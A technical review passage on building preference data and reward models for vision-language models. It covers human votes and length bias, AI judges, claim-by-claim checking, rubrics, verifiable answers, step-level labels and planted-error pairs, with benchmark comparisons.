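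`P(first answer wins) = sigmoid(difference in model strength + γ · difference in style)`

Fitting this formula to the votes estimates `γ`, the influence of a style feature such as length, separately from the models' strength. Length had by far the largest influence of the features tested, with a coefficient of 0.46 for image descriptions, 0.36 for creative writing and 0.19 for homework.

For two equally strong models, a one-unit difference on the normalised length scale would give the longer answer a 61% chance of winning for image descriptions and 55% for homework. Chou and colleagues suspect that most VLMs identify the main contents of an image correctly, so users choose between answers by style. InternVL2 and Reka Flash, two VLMs that wrote unusually long answers, dropped in the rankings after the adjustment for style.

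Some of this preference is reasonable, because a longer description can contain more correct details. The coefficient does not distinguish useful details from padding. A reward model trained on the votes also has difficulty distinguishing them, so it may learn to reward both.

Trained annotators may also favour longer answers. MM-RLHF's guidelines reserve the top faithfulness level for answers that "include useful additional details", and the top helpfulness level for those with "rich insights". An accurate one-sentence answer may therefore score lower than an accurate paragraph, even when the user wanted one sentence. However, the guidelines require annotators to check the details against the image, which a voter may not do.

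### How often people agree

Chou and colleagues had three experts, all PhD students, label the same 100 VisionArena conversations. With ties excluded, the experts agreed with one another 77% of the time and with the users 72% of the time. These figures fell to 59% and 56% when ties were included. Lu and colleagues found 72.5% agreement between WildVision's users and two experts, also on 100 samples.

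Users therefore agreed with the experts nearly as much as the experts agreed with one another. This supports using votes to measure general preference. It does not show that the votes were accurate, because the experts also labelled by preference and may have liked longer answers for the same reasons.

Disagreement also limits how well any reward model can predict individual labels. Suppose each expert independently picks the more popular answer with probability `p`. Two experts then agree with probability `p² + (1 − p)²`, which equals 0.77 when `p` is about 0.87. Under this simple assumption, a reward model that always chose the more popular answer would disagree with about 13% of individual labels.

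More data reduces the effect of random disagreement, because mistakes in opposite directions tend to cancel out, but it doesn't correct a shared preference for longer answers, which biases every batch of votes in the same direction. A smaller set of carefully checked labels can therefore be more useful than a much larger set of votes if accuracy is the aim.

Zhang and colleagues do not report how often MM-RLHF's annotators agreed with one another, which makes it hard to judge their claim that GPT-4o is a much worse labeller than a human expert. GPT-4o matched the annotators on 74% of the pairs in their test. That would be poor if a second annotator matched the first 95% of the time, but unremarkable if people agreed only as often as VisionArena's experts did.

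GPT-4o matched the annotators on 95% of pairs for long questions, which took more than eight minutes each, but only 56% for short ones. This was unexpected because Zhang and colleagues had argued that long answers especially need human labels, since their errors are subtle. The test had only ten long questions, so the result could be chance. If it holds up in a larger comparison, developers could leave many long answers to an AI judge and have annotators concentrate on short ones.

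## Preferences labelled by AI judges

An AI judge makes labelling cheap. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-4V scored the four answers to each prompt for 0.4 cents, which comes to about $330 for the dataset's 82,400 prompts. Human labelling for MM-RLHF, which has fewer than half as many prompts, took two months.

In the basic procedure, a developer collects prompts, samples answers from several VLMs, uses an AI judge to score or rank the answers, and turns the results into preference pairs.

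### Scoring a pool of answers

For VLFeedback, Li and colleagues took prompts from existing datasets on conversation, academic tasks, documents and medical images, along with some meant to provoke unsafe answers. For each prompt, they picked at least four models at random from a pool of 12, which ranged from small open VLMs to GPT-4V. GPT-4V then rated four answers in a single call, giving each a score from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness and ethical considerations, with reasons.

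The answer with the higher average rating becomes the chosen one. An answer rated 4 for helpfulness, 2 for accuracy and 5 for safety averages 3.67, the same as a helpful, accurate but harmful answer rated 5, 5 and 1, so a hallucination and a safety failure can lower the average equally. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a plain average may not be the best way to combine the ratings.

Six pairs per prompt would give at least 494,000 pairs, but the dataset has 399,400, probably because GPT-4V often gave two answers the same average score.

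To check the labels, Li and colleagues asked people to compare 200 pairs under the same guidelines. GPT-4V's labels matched theirs 76% of the time, the same rate as between the people themselves. On 200 pairs from the unsafe prompts, GPT-4V matched people 71% of the time, and people matched one another 69% of the time. This agreement is good, but many of the comparisons were probably easy because the answers came from models of very different quality. In some of the disagreements, GPT-4V had misjudged what was in the image.

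The low price matters because small numbers of pairs had little effect. Li and colleagues tuned Qwen-VL-Chat, an open VLM, on the pairs with DPO. Its MM-Vet score was 45.7 before tuning, 45.1 with a fifth of the data and 49.9 with all of it. They also compared 1,400 VLFeedback pairs with the 1,400 human corrections in RLHF-V. The human corrections reduced hallucinations but lowered the MM-Vet score, whereas the AI-labelled pairs raised the score and left hallucinations about the same.

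### Training an open model to judge

Every VLFeedback label required a call to GPT-4V. *LLaVA-Critic* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead used closed models to build a training set for an open judge, which can label new pairs without further fees. The set has 113,000 examples based on 46,000 images.

About 73,000 of the examples contain a single answer. GPT-4o scored each answer and explained the score, following the grading instructions of seven existing benchmarks. The other 40,000 compare two answers. The verdicts for 25,000 of these, including 5,000 ties, come from GPT-4V's ratings in VLFeedback. The other 15,000 come from human labels in LLaVA-RLHF and RLHF-V. GPT-4o only wrote the reasons for these verdicts.

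Xiong and colleagues trained two sizes of LLaVA-OneVision on this data and compared the models' judgments with people's. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 WildVision votes and on MLLM-as-a-Judge, a human-labelled benchmark, with ties excluded.

| Judge | WildVision votes | MLLM-as-a-Judge |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 64.0% | 55.0% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 72.2% | 68.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 70.8% | 70.1% |
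| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 73.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4V | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o | 73.4% | 73.6% |

The smaller model gained far more than the larger one, which was already a fairly good judge. On the WildVision votes, the best models all score about 73%. Human experts agreed with WildVision's users 72.5% of the time, so there may be little room for any judge to do better on this test.

Xiong and colleagues then used LLaVA-Critic to label answers for three rounds of DPO. They estimate that labelling the same answers with GPT-4o would have cost about $690. That is affordable for most laboratories, but the cost recurs with every new model and every change to the training recipe.

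### Checking an answer claim by claim

*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) removed closed models from the process. An open VLM is a poor judge of a long description, so the paper broke the task into questions the model could answer.

One model writes several answers to the same prompt, using different random seeds. A language model then splits each answer into separate factual claims, leaving out opinions, and turns each claim into a yes-or-no question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" An open VLM, the labeller, looks at the image and gives a probability for each reply. The answer's score is

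`S = −(number of claims for which P(no) > P(yes))`

If one answer has one rejected claim and another has three, their scores are −1 and −3, and the first becomes the chosen answer. Yu and colleagues keep at most two pairs per prompt. They also drop pairs whose chosen answer is too short, so that the average lengths of chosen and rejected answers differ by less than one word.

They compared labelling methods by tuning LLaVA-1.5-7B on the resulting pairs. The last column shows the share of the tuned model's image descriptions that mentioned objects not in the image. Before tuning, the share was 54.5%.

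| Labeller and method | Human agreement with pairs | Descriptions with invented objects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, whole answer | 66.7% | 53.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B, claim by claim | 96.7% | 20.6% |
| OmniLMM 12B, claim by claim | 90.0% | 33.0% |
| GPT-4V, whole answer (VLFeedback) | 92.3% | 37.9% |

Splitting the answers made an almost useless labeller better than GPT-4V at this task. The agreement figures look much higher than VLFeedback's 76%, but they include ties, because people counted as agreeing whenever they thought the chosen answer was at least as good as the rejected one.

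The method counts only false claims, so it ignores everything else about an answer. In the bicycle-rental example, the user asks how many more rentals there were in June than in May. The answer "There were 510 rentals in June" makes one claim, which is true, so it gets the same perfect score as an answer that correctly gives the difference as 90. A closed judge can mark the first answer down for not answering the question.

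Xiong and colleagues found signs of this trade-off when they compared versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B trained with different labels. On MMHal-Bench, where a higher score means fewer hallucinations, the model's score rose from 1.94 to 3.04 with RLAIF-V's labels but only to 2.07 with LLaVA-Critic's. On MM-Vet, however, it fell from 31.1 to 26.7 with RLAIF-V's labels and rose to 32.2 with LLaVA-Critic's. On WildVision, it fell from 20.4 to 19.2 with RLAIF-V's labels and rose to 29.2 with LLaVA-Critic's. The two methods used different prompts and amounts of data, so the labels may not explain all of the difference.

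Collecting preference data with open models also takes time and computing power. Yu and colleagues spent 48 hours on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs collecting data for the 7-billion-parameter model, and only six hours training it.

### Where AI labels go wrong

In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues criticise VLFeedback, LLaVA-Critic and IXC-2.5-Reward for relying on judges that may not know the right answer. If GPT-4V misreads May's bar in a chart as 465, it will calculate a difference of 45 and prefer "45" to the correct "90". The problem is most serious for short answers, because in a longer one a judge may notice faulty arithmetic or an object that isn't there, even if it could not have written a good answer itself. For some LLaVA-Critic prompts, GPT-4o received reference answers, but it had written them itself, so misreading a chart could affect both the reference answer and the judgement.

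Position bias mostly adds noise if a judge sees the answers in random order, but if one model's answers always come first, the bias consistently favours that model and the reward model can learn to favour it too. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier studies of position bias in closed models but don't measure it in the datasets they criticise.

One remedy is to compare every pair in both orders. To build preference pairs for DPO, Xiong and colleagues had LLaVA-Critic do this with five answers per prompt, which took 20 comparisons instead of ten. For each answer, they added up its scores and subtracted the scores of the answers it was compared with. The answer with the highest total became the chosen one, and the answer with the lowest became the rejected one.

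Style bias arises when better models write most of the chosen responses. In VLFeedback, GPT-4V gave its own answers an average rating of 4.70, and the next-best model averaged 3.95. GPT-4V's answers may have been that much better, since it was the strongest model in the pool, or it may have favoured its own writing. Either way, a reward model could predict many of the labels by recognising GPT-4V's prose. Human labels don't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues raise the same objection to MM-RLHF, where people ranked answers from a fixed set of models.

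Li and colleagues tested what a VLM learns from authorship alone by ignoring the ratings and always marking GPT-4V's answer as chosen. After DPO on these pairs, Qwen-VL-Chat's perception score on MME, a benchmark that expects short answers in a fixed format, fell from 1,439 to 1,210. After DPO with the real ratings, it rose to 1,540. The VLM trained on authorship had learned to write detailed answers even when the question called for a brief one. The ratings therefore contained useful information beyond authorship, though they may still have carried some style bias.

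RLAIF-V takes both answers in a pair from the same model, which avoids differences between writers. Yu and colleagues tested this choice by replacing the preferred answers with human-written corrections. The corrections were more accurate, yet the share of the trained VLM's descriptions with invented objects rose from 10.1% to 25.7%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the VLM learned superficial patterns in the human text. But the original pairs had another advantage, because the VLM had written both answers itself and was learning from its own mistakes. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

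### The DT2IT-MRM labelling pipeline

Zhang and colleagues designed their pipeline, published in April 2026, to address all of these faults. They start with prompts that already have a reference answer. For each prompt, they randomly pick one of six models, which include GPT-5-chat and open VLMs with 7 to 38 billion parameters. That model generates all the candidate answers, so the good and bad ones share a style. A high sampling temperature makes them differ in content.

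GPT-5.2 then scores the candidates together, using the reference answer and the six criteria described earlier. It first writes an answer of its own. A candidate's overall score is the weighted average of its scores on the criteria:

`S = w_1·s_1 + w_2·s_2 + … + w_6·s_6`

Here each `s` is a score from 0 to 10, and the weights `w` add up to 1.

Suppose the prompt is the bicycle-rental question, the reference answer is "90", and the selected model writes three responses:

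- A: "June had 510 rentals and May had 420, so the difference is 90."
- B: "June had 510 rentals and May had 465, so the difference is 45."
- C: "There were 510 rentals in June."

GPT-5.2 might give accuracy a weight of 0.5, helpfulness 0.3, completeness 0.2 and the other criteria 0. If C scores 8 for accuracy, because what it says is true, but 2 for helpfulness and 1 for completeness, its overall score is 4.0 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 4.8. B might score 2, 4 and 7 on the same three criteria, for an overall score of 1.0 + 1.2 + 1.4 = 3.6.

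GPT-5.2 then scores each response again without seeing the others, so their order can't affect the scores. This time it might give B some credit for attempting the calculation.

| Response | Scored together | Scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 9.8 |
| B | 3.6 | 4.7 |
| C | 4.8 | 4.3 |

GPT-5.2 scores the responses together in one round and separately in the other, and a pair is kept only if both rounds put its responses in the same order. For example, response A beats B and C in both rounds, so both of those pairs are kept. The pair of B and C is dropped because C wins when the responses are scored together and B wins when they are scored separately.

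Between the two rounds, the pipeline deals with sets of responses that are too alike. If all three responses had been correct, Zhang and colleagues would have added noise to the chart and asked the same model again. The model might then misread a bar and write a wrong answer in its usual style. If all three had been wrong, they would have picked a closed model at random from several, given it the reference answer, and asked it for a better response.

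The second rule brings back some of the style bias that the pipeline is meant to remove, because the chosen and rejected responses now come from different models. Varying the closed model keeps any single style from always being preferred, but a reward model could still learn to prefer the prose of closed models in general.

### Testing the pipeline

Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs from each version of the pipeline and tested it on 6,128 pairs from three benchmarks.

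| Version | Training pairs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scored together only | 355,000 | 76.1% |
| With added responses for uniform sets | 405,000 | 76.9% |
| With separate scoring as well | 337,000 | 78.7% |

The added responses improved accuracy by 0.8 points, or about 49 test pairs, a gain so small that a second training run might not reproduce it. Separate scoring helped more, raising accuracy on all three benchmarks even though it removed 68,000 pairs.

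Zhang and colleagues credit this gain to less position bias. It could also come from asking the judge twice, because a second judgment removes pairs whose labels are uncertain for any reason. Scoring the candidates together twice, in different orders, would help show how much the separate format matters.

The first version in the table already used one author per prompt and showed GPT-5.2 the reference answer. The ablation therefore doesn't test whether using one author reduces style bias, or whether the reference answer helps judges that cannot answer the question themselves. RLAIF-V's experiment with human corrections is the closest evidence for using one author.

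A second comparison sets the new pairs against equal numbers from older datasets.

| Training data | Pairs | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | MM-RLHF benchmark | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF-V | 83,000 | 77.9% | 71.9% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| New pairs | 83,000 | 76.3% | 79.1% | 76.5% | 78.5% |
| VLFeedback | 317,000 | 63.4% | 74.9% | 81.8% | 72.7% |
| New pairs | 317,000 | 77.9% | 79.1% | 80.6% | 78.9% |

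RLAIF-V's pairs did best on VL-RewardBench, where most questions test hallucination, but fell well behind on the broader Multimodal RewardBench. Overall, they slightly outperformed VLFeedback with about a quarter as many pairs. The new pairs clearly outperformed both overall, but it is unclear which part of the pipeline made them better, because GPT-5.2 is about two years newer than GPT-4V and the prompts and answer-writing models also differ.

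More of the new data added little. Going from 83,000 pairs to 317,000 raised overall accuracy by only 0.4 points.

### Labels from written criteria

An overall score does not show why a judge preferred one response over another. In 2026, several teams had judges record a verdict on each criterion in a written list, called a rubric.

*Omni-RRM* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same five criteria for every prompt: fluency, relevance, accuracy, reasoning and safety. It pairs an answer from a stronger model with one from a weaker model, such as the 7-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL. Two closed judges, GPT-4o-mini and Doubao-1.5-Pro, each score both answers and give reasons for every criterion, so the stronger model's answer is not automatically preferred.

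Kong and colleagues discard a pair if the judges prefer different answers or give scores that are far apart. Otherwise they average the scores and merge the reasons. This left about 41,000 pairs, 17,000 on images and the rest on video or audio. A second judge can catch mistakes that a single judge, such as GPT-5.2 in *DT2IT-MRM*, might repeat when asked twice. However, when a stronger model is paired with a weaker one, the stronger model probably wrote most of the chosen answers, so style bias remains a risk.

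A fixed rubric also cannot include what a particular chart shows. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) uses advanced reasoning models, both closed and open, to write a separate checklist for each question.

Each item on the checklist has a criterion, a correct reference and a weight from 1 to 3. Yu and colleagues give the models that write the checklist a dataset's human answers only if those answers are trustworthy. An open VLM, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, then scores a response 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item. It does this three times, and Yu and colleagues use the median.

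For the bicycle-rental question, an essential item with a weight of 3 might require the answer 90, and two additional items with weights of 2 each might require the correct figures for May and June. Response A meets all three and scores 7, while B and C score 2 each for the June figure. A can be the chosen response because it meets the essential item, and B and C can be rejected because they fail it. The two scores in a pair must also differ by a minimum margin, which Yu and colleagues set at 5 in their ablations, so A would form a pair with either B or C.

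The checklists raised the open VLM's average accuracy as a judge on five preference benchmarks from 71.7% to 74.8% without any training. Asking it to reason step by step without a checklist lowered its accuracy to 69.2%. GPT-5.4 scored 74.9% without a checklist, but the comparison favours the open VLM because a checklist from a stronger model can contain the answer. The checklists also lowered the open VLM's accuracy on one of the five benchmarks, MLLM-as-a-Judge, from 70.7% to 69.1%.

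*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) starts with an existing preference label and generates a rubric to explain it. A verifier model then applies the rubric to the original pair, and the method revises or discards the rubric if the result doesn't match the label. This check catches rubrics that contradict their labels, but it can't catch a wrong label, because a model may be able to write a plausible rubric for that too.

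### Whether the judge sets a ceiling

A reward model trained on a closed judge's labels can outperform the judge. GPT-5.2 labelled all 337,000 pairs from the DT2IT-MRM pipeline, and Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on them. Their model scored 78.7% overall across the benchmarks, compared with 74.1% for GPT-5.2 when prompted as a judge.

The most likely reason is that, when GPT-5.2 labelled the training data, it was given the reference answers, and the pipeline kept only the pairs on which its two rounds of scoring agreed. Neither applied on the benchmarks. The reward model also started from a capable VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, and random labelling mistakes tend to cancel out over many pairs.

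The judge, GPT-5.2, still does better than the trained reward model in some areas. On Multimodal RewardBench, GPT-5.2 scored 77.5% on knowledge and 62.5% on coding, while the final DT2IT-MRM model, which also learned from other datasets, scored 75.7% and 52.6%. DT2IT-MRM was ahead on general correctness, by 79.5% to 60.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute its lower scores to gaps in their training data, which has no pairs about code. If they are right, filling those gaps would narrow the difference without a better judge.

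In other projects, models trained on AI labels have sometimes surpassed the models that labelled their data. LLaVA-Critic-72B roughly matched the closed models that had helped to label its data, without clearly surpassing them. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B, after several rounds of tuning, invented objects in 10.5% of its descriptions, compared with 12.6% for the larger model that had labelled its answers. When OmniLMM 12B was tuned on labels it had given its own answers, its rate fell from 19.4% to 4.5%. A model can give useful labels for a task it performs imperfectly because checking one claim at a time is easier than writing a whole description without a mistake.

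The filter is less likely to remove mistakes that a judge makes consistently. If GPT-5.2 overrates confident wording, it will probably do so whether it scores responses together or separately, so both rounds will produce the same wrong order and the filter will keep the pair.

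## Pairs made by checking answers or planting errors

Developers can label a preference pair without asking anyone which response is better overall. If a question has a known answer, a verifier can mark one response right and another wrong. If it doesn't, a developer can pair a good response with a copy that has an error added. Both methods are inexpensive, but the label reflects only what the verifier checked or the developer changed.

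### Mathematics

MMPR is a dataset of about 3 million pairs from the team behind InternVL, a family of open VLMs. About 2.5 million of the pairs come from questions with known answers. In *Enhancing the Reasoning Ability of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had InternVL2 models write up to 32 solutions to each question, reasoning step by step and ending with a clearly marked final answer. They separated the solutions whose final answer matched the known one from the rest, which included those without a clear final answer. They then made up to 15 pairs per question, each with one solution from each group.

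In one MMPR problem, the diagonals of quadrilateral ABCD meet at O. Their lengths add up to 16, and side CD is 6. The task is to find the perimeter of triangle ABO, with 8, 10, 12 and 14 as the options. The chosen solution treats ABCD as a parallelogram, so the diagonals cut each other in half and AO + BO = 8. Opposite sides are equal, so AB = 6 and the perimeter is 14. A wrong solution might stop after the first step and answer 8. If 20 of the 32 solutions answered 14, pairing each of them with each of the other 12 would give 240 possible pairs, and the team would keep at most 15.

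The dataset concentrates on questions that the models answer correctly only some of the time, because a question they always or never get right yields no pairs. Both solutions in a pair come from InternVL2 models, which limits style bias. Correct solutions are still slightly shorter, averaging 300 tokens compared with 350 for rejected ones.

Wang and colleagues used MMPR to tune InternVL2-8B instead of training a reward model. The table compares this tuning with SFT on the chosen responses alone. All scores are for step-by-step answers.

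| Benchmark | Before | SFT on chosen responses | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3CoT (reasoning across subjects) | 57.0 | 67.8 | 79.2 |
| MathVista (mathematics with images) | 56.8 | 64.2 | 67.0 |
| MM-Vet (a mix of skills) | 54.7 | 53.8 | 56.2 |
| POPE (whether objects are present) | 82.9 | 84.0 | 88.1 |

The model improved more when training also included the rejected responses. The M3CoT result overstates the dataset's benefit because MMPR includes M3CoT questions. MathVista is a fairer test, and SFT alone produced most of the gain there.

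DPO alone worked less well. It widened the gap between good and bad solutions but made both less probable, and 16.4% of the tuned model's responses were so garbled or repetitive that the team could not extract an answer. Adding an SFT loss on the chosen response and a loss that scores each response separately cut these failures to 0.3%.

### Charts and documents

A program can check a number read from a chart, a name on a poster or the total on a receipt. In one MMPR example, a restaurant receipt lists three meals costing 12.90, 6.90 and 9.90 ringgit. The chosen solution gives the total as 29.70. The rejected one copies the prices correctly and adds them up to 29.70, but answers 30.00, the cash the customer handed over. A judge comparing the two transcriptions might see little difference, but comparing the final answers reveals the error.

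Another example asks for the value marked "total" in one row of a chart. The correct solution reads it as 1,000. The rejected one states that the chart doesn't show the value directly, adds up the rest of the row instead, and repeats the sum until it reaches the length limit. In both examples, the rejected solution finds relevant figures but then uses the wrong one or combines them wrongly.

Exact matching is unreliable when a correct answer can take many forms, so Wang and colleagues excluded general visual questions and documents from answer checking. If the reference is a single word, a program may reject a synonym or a complete sentence that means the same thing. A correct response can then be labeled as the rejected one in a pair, and the Bradley-Terry loss gives such mistakes a large influence.

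Summaries are even harder to check, because two good ones may share few words and choose different details. Descriptions of a page's layout have the same problem. A program could check whether a summary contains a particular figure, but not whether the figure should be there. For open-ended questions, Wang and colleagues planted errors instead of checking answers.

### Instruction following

Many instructions set constraints that a short program can test, such as a word limit, a required keyword, a list format or a ban on capital letters. The 20-to-30-word limit on the chefs' answer is one of these. The rule against mentioning any utensil is harder to test. A list of forbidden words would catch "knife" but might miss "blade", and it could wrongly reject an answer that mentions a fork in the road. Checking tone requires a judge, as does checking any constraint that depends on what the image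 shows.

*MMMT-IF* (2024) presents a test in which code can check every instruction. The instructions are scattered through a conversation about images, and a model has to follow those that still apply. Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did worse when there were many instructions. The paper attributes this mainly to the difficulty of finding the instructions in the conversation rather than following them. It also suggests using the check results as rewards in reinforcement learning.

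To build the MM-IFDPO-23k pairs with MM-IFEngine, Ding and colleagues instead generated each rejected response with some constraints or the image withheld. This works for constraints on tone as well as for word limits. A rejected response may still obey a withheld constraint by accident, and a program could remove many of these pairs, but only for constraints that it can test.

*Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) argues for constraints that depend more on the image. A model tuned on its DPO pairs scored 66.1 on visual instruction following, and one tuned on the MM-IFEngine pairs scored 61.2. The same team designed the data and the main test, which gave the team's pairs an advantage. The result still suggests that training a model to obey word limits prepares it poorly for instructions such as "describe only the objects on the left".

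### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Checking only final answers can put bad reasoning on the chosen side of a pair. In the geometry problem, a solution could misuse a theorem about circles and still be chosen because it picked the correct answer, 14. With four options, a random guess would be correct a quarter of the time.

One remedy is to label each step by how often a VLM can get from it to the right answer. This is how the team behind *VisualPRM* built VisualPRM400K. It sampled four solutions to each question, divided each into at most 12 steps, and had a model finish the solution 16 times from every step. A step's expected accuracy is

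`mc_i = correct continuations from step i / all continuations from step i`

The team labelled a step correct if `mc_i` was above zero, meaning at least one of the 16 continuations reached the known answer. The table applies this rule to an invented solution to the geometry problem.

| Step | Continuations that answer 14 | mc | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. O halves both diagonals, so AO + BO = 8. | 12 of 16 | 0.75 | Correct |
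| 2. AB is half of AO + BO, so AB = 4. | 1 of 16 | 0.06 | Correct |
| 3. The perimeter is 8 + 4 = 12. | 0 of 16 | 0 | Incorrect |

The second step is wrong, but it counts as correct because one continuation corrected the mistake and reached the right answer. A lucky guess can also make a wrong step count as correct. If all 16 continuations chose at random among four options, at least one would be right 99% of the time. Only about 10% of the 2 million steps in VisualPRM400K are labelled incorrect, whereas people marked 29% of steps as incorrect in VisualProcessBench, the team's human-labelled test. The two sets use different questions and models, so the gap doesn't measure the labelling error rate, but it is consistent with a rule that is lenient by design.

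The team reports that a stricter threshold made the trained reward model worse. Continuations also measure whether a step is useful to the model that continues from it, which can differ from whether the step is true. In a very hard problem, all 16 continuations from a correct step could fail.

Labelling the whole dataset took about 32 million continuations. For the benchmark, 13 people labelled 26,950 steps in three days at about $37 per person per day, or roughly five cents a step. At that rate, human labels for 2 million steps would have cost about $107,000.

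The trained model, VisualPRM, has 8 billion parameters. It reads a solution one step at a time and predicts the probability that each step is correct. The solution's score is the average of these probabilities. The team used it to choose the best of eight solutions and averaged the results over seven reasoning benchmarks.

| VLM | One solution | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V2.6-8B | 29.5 | 37.5 |
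| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4 | 45.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.8 | 41.2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 46.0 | 51.9 |

To find out how much the step labels contributed, the team trained an outcome reward model on nearly the same data, with one label per solution. With eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B, VisualPRM did only 1.5 points better, so most of its 8.4-point gain came from having a trained scorer at all. Step labels matter more when the reward model has to choose from many candidates, and VisualPRM's lead grew to 4.3 points with 128 solutions. The outcome model did worse with 128 solutions than with 64, perhaps because a larger pool contains more bad solutions that happen to score well.

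VisualPRM was less impressive at finding individual mistakes. It had a macro F1 score of 62.0 on VisualProcessBench, slightly above GPT-4o's 60.3, where random guessing scores 50. Macro F1 gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect steps. *VRPRM* reports 69.18 for a reward model that reasons before judging each step. That model was trained on 5,500 examples with written reasoning and 40,000 without, about a ninth as many as VisualPRM400K contains, so using the labels better seems to have mattered more than having more of them.

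### Planting errors in good answers

*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2024) presents POVID, which builds preference pairs by adding errors to good answers. The team took 17,000 examples from the data used to train LLaVA, an open VLM, and kept the original answers as the chosen responses. GPT-4V then rewrote each answer to include plausible mistakes, producing the rejected responses.

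For image descriptions, GPT-4V added objects that often appear with those in the picture, changed the relationships between objects, or altered attributes such as colour. One original answer describes two men in a small boat with a television. The rewritten version gives them fishing poles, which are plausible in a boat but absent from the picture. For reasoning questions, GPT-4V put mistakes into the reasoning and changed the final answer only if the mistakes required it. The method can thus produce pairs in which both responses give the correct answer but only one reasons properly, a difference that a verifier checking only final answers would miss.

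Zhou and colleagues also wanted to correct the mistakes that the VLM itself tends to make. They added random noise to the image:

`noised image = √a × image + √(1 − a) × noise`

Here `a` is between 0 and 1, and a smaller value means more noise. The VLM receives the noised image and the beginning of the good answer, and predicts the next token. For a picture of a knife and a plate, it might continue "there are a knife and" with "fork", because knives and forks often appear together in text. With too much noise, it starts to write "pixel" instead, which teaches it nothing about hallucination. The researchers collected these predictions one token at a time during DPO, so the rejected text changed as the VLM improved. Other teams can reuse the 17,000 edited answers, but not the noise-based responses, which exist only during training.

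Before tuning, 66.8% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions mentioned an object not in the image. Tuning with the edited answers lowered this to 39.6%, with the noised images to 50.4%, and with both to 31.8%. The score on MM-Vet, which tests broader skills, rose only from 30.5 to 31.8.

For MMPR's open-ended questions, Wang and colleagues used a simpler method that needs no closed model. They took a response from an InternVL2 model, cut it in half, and had InternVL2-8B write a new second half without seeing the image. They labelled the original response as chosen and the altered one as rejected. In one example, a form lists Procter & Gamble as the source of a research grant. Without the image, the model attributed the money to the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation and added details about its work.

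About 750,000 MMPR pairs come from this method, which is cheap, but nobody checks the chosen response. The labels assume that removing the image makes a response worse, which is usually but not always true. In one published pair, both responses conclude that two magnets repel each other. The chosen response puts the north pole on the left of each magnet, which would place opposite poles next to each other and make them attract. The rejected response's conclusion is at least consistent with its description.

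Wang and colleagues compared several ways of making rejected responses. They kept the prompts and chosen responses from RLAIF-V, replaced the rejected ones, and trained InternVL2-8B on each version. Lower figures are better.

| Source of rejected responses | Invented objects, Object HalBench | Hallucinated answers, MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 18.4% | 40.6% |
| POVID | 10.5% | 38.5% |
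| STIC | 9.4% | 37.5% |
| SeVa | 9.1% | 39.6% |
| RLAIF-V's claim-by-claim checks | 7.3% | 32.3% |
| Second half written without the image | 7.6% | 31.3% |

Writing half the response without the image worked about as well as checking every claim, and used 57.5% as many tokens per pair. The team suspects that distorted images work less well because they are rare in VLMs' training data, so the models respond with obvious nonsense. Text without images is common in that data, so the mistakes VLMs make without an image remain plausible.

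The size of the change also matters. The rate of invented objects was 7.6% when the model kept half of the original response, 9.3% when it kept only the first quarter, and 11.6% when it kept three quarters. The team attributes the higher rates to the two responses being too different when the model kept a quarter and too similar when it kept three quarters.

### A reward model trained on altered captions

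POVID and MMPR tune a VLM directly. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, October 2026) instead uses planted errors to train a reward model without human preference labels. It alters the captions but not the input images.

The chosen responses are human-written captions for images in PixMo, a public dataset. A program makes the rejected responses. Half of them change a single detail, so "two brown horses beside a red fence" might become "two brown horses beside a blue fence". Another 15% change every colour, number and spatial word. The rest replace the end of the caption with part of another, shuffle and drop sentences, or use a caption from a different image. The program uses no model and can produce 22,000 pairs in ten seconds on one processor core.

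The reward model is a Qwen3-VL model with a small scoring layer. Li and colleagues freeze the VLM and train only this layer, which has 2,048 weights in the 2-billion-parameter version. The scoring layer uses the average hidden state of the response tokens, taken from a layer below the top of the network. In the 4-billion-parameter version, moving down six layers raised accuracy by 5.8 points on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench that the team considers informative. The team chose the layer using that benchmark's human labels, so the results on it are not fully independent of human preferences.

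Training uses the Bradley-Terry loss, but compares every chosen caption in a batch of eight pairs with every rejected one, for 64 comparisons. Eight of these compare a caption with its own altered copy. The other 56 compare captions of different images, each scored with its own image, so in theory the scores should be more comparable across prompts than those from ordinary preference training.

The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o. It was roughly level with GPT-4o on Multimodal RewardBench (73.3% vs. 72.8%) and MMRB2 (59.9% vs. 59.7%). The same Qwen model scored 64.6% on MMRB2 when the team simply prompted it to act as a judge, though judging takes more computation.

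The gain on VL-RewardBench depends heavily on hallucination pairs. The model got 81.0% of these right, compared with 66.3% of the reasoning pairs and 47.5% of the general ones, which is slightly below chance. This is largely what one would expect from a model that learned by spotting false details in captions.

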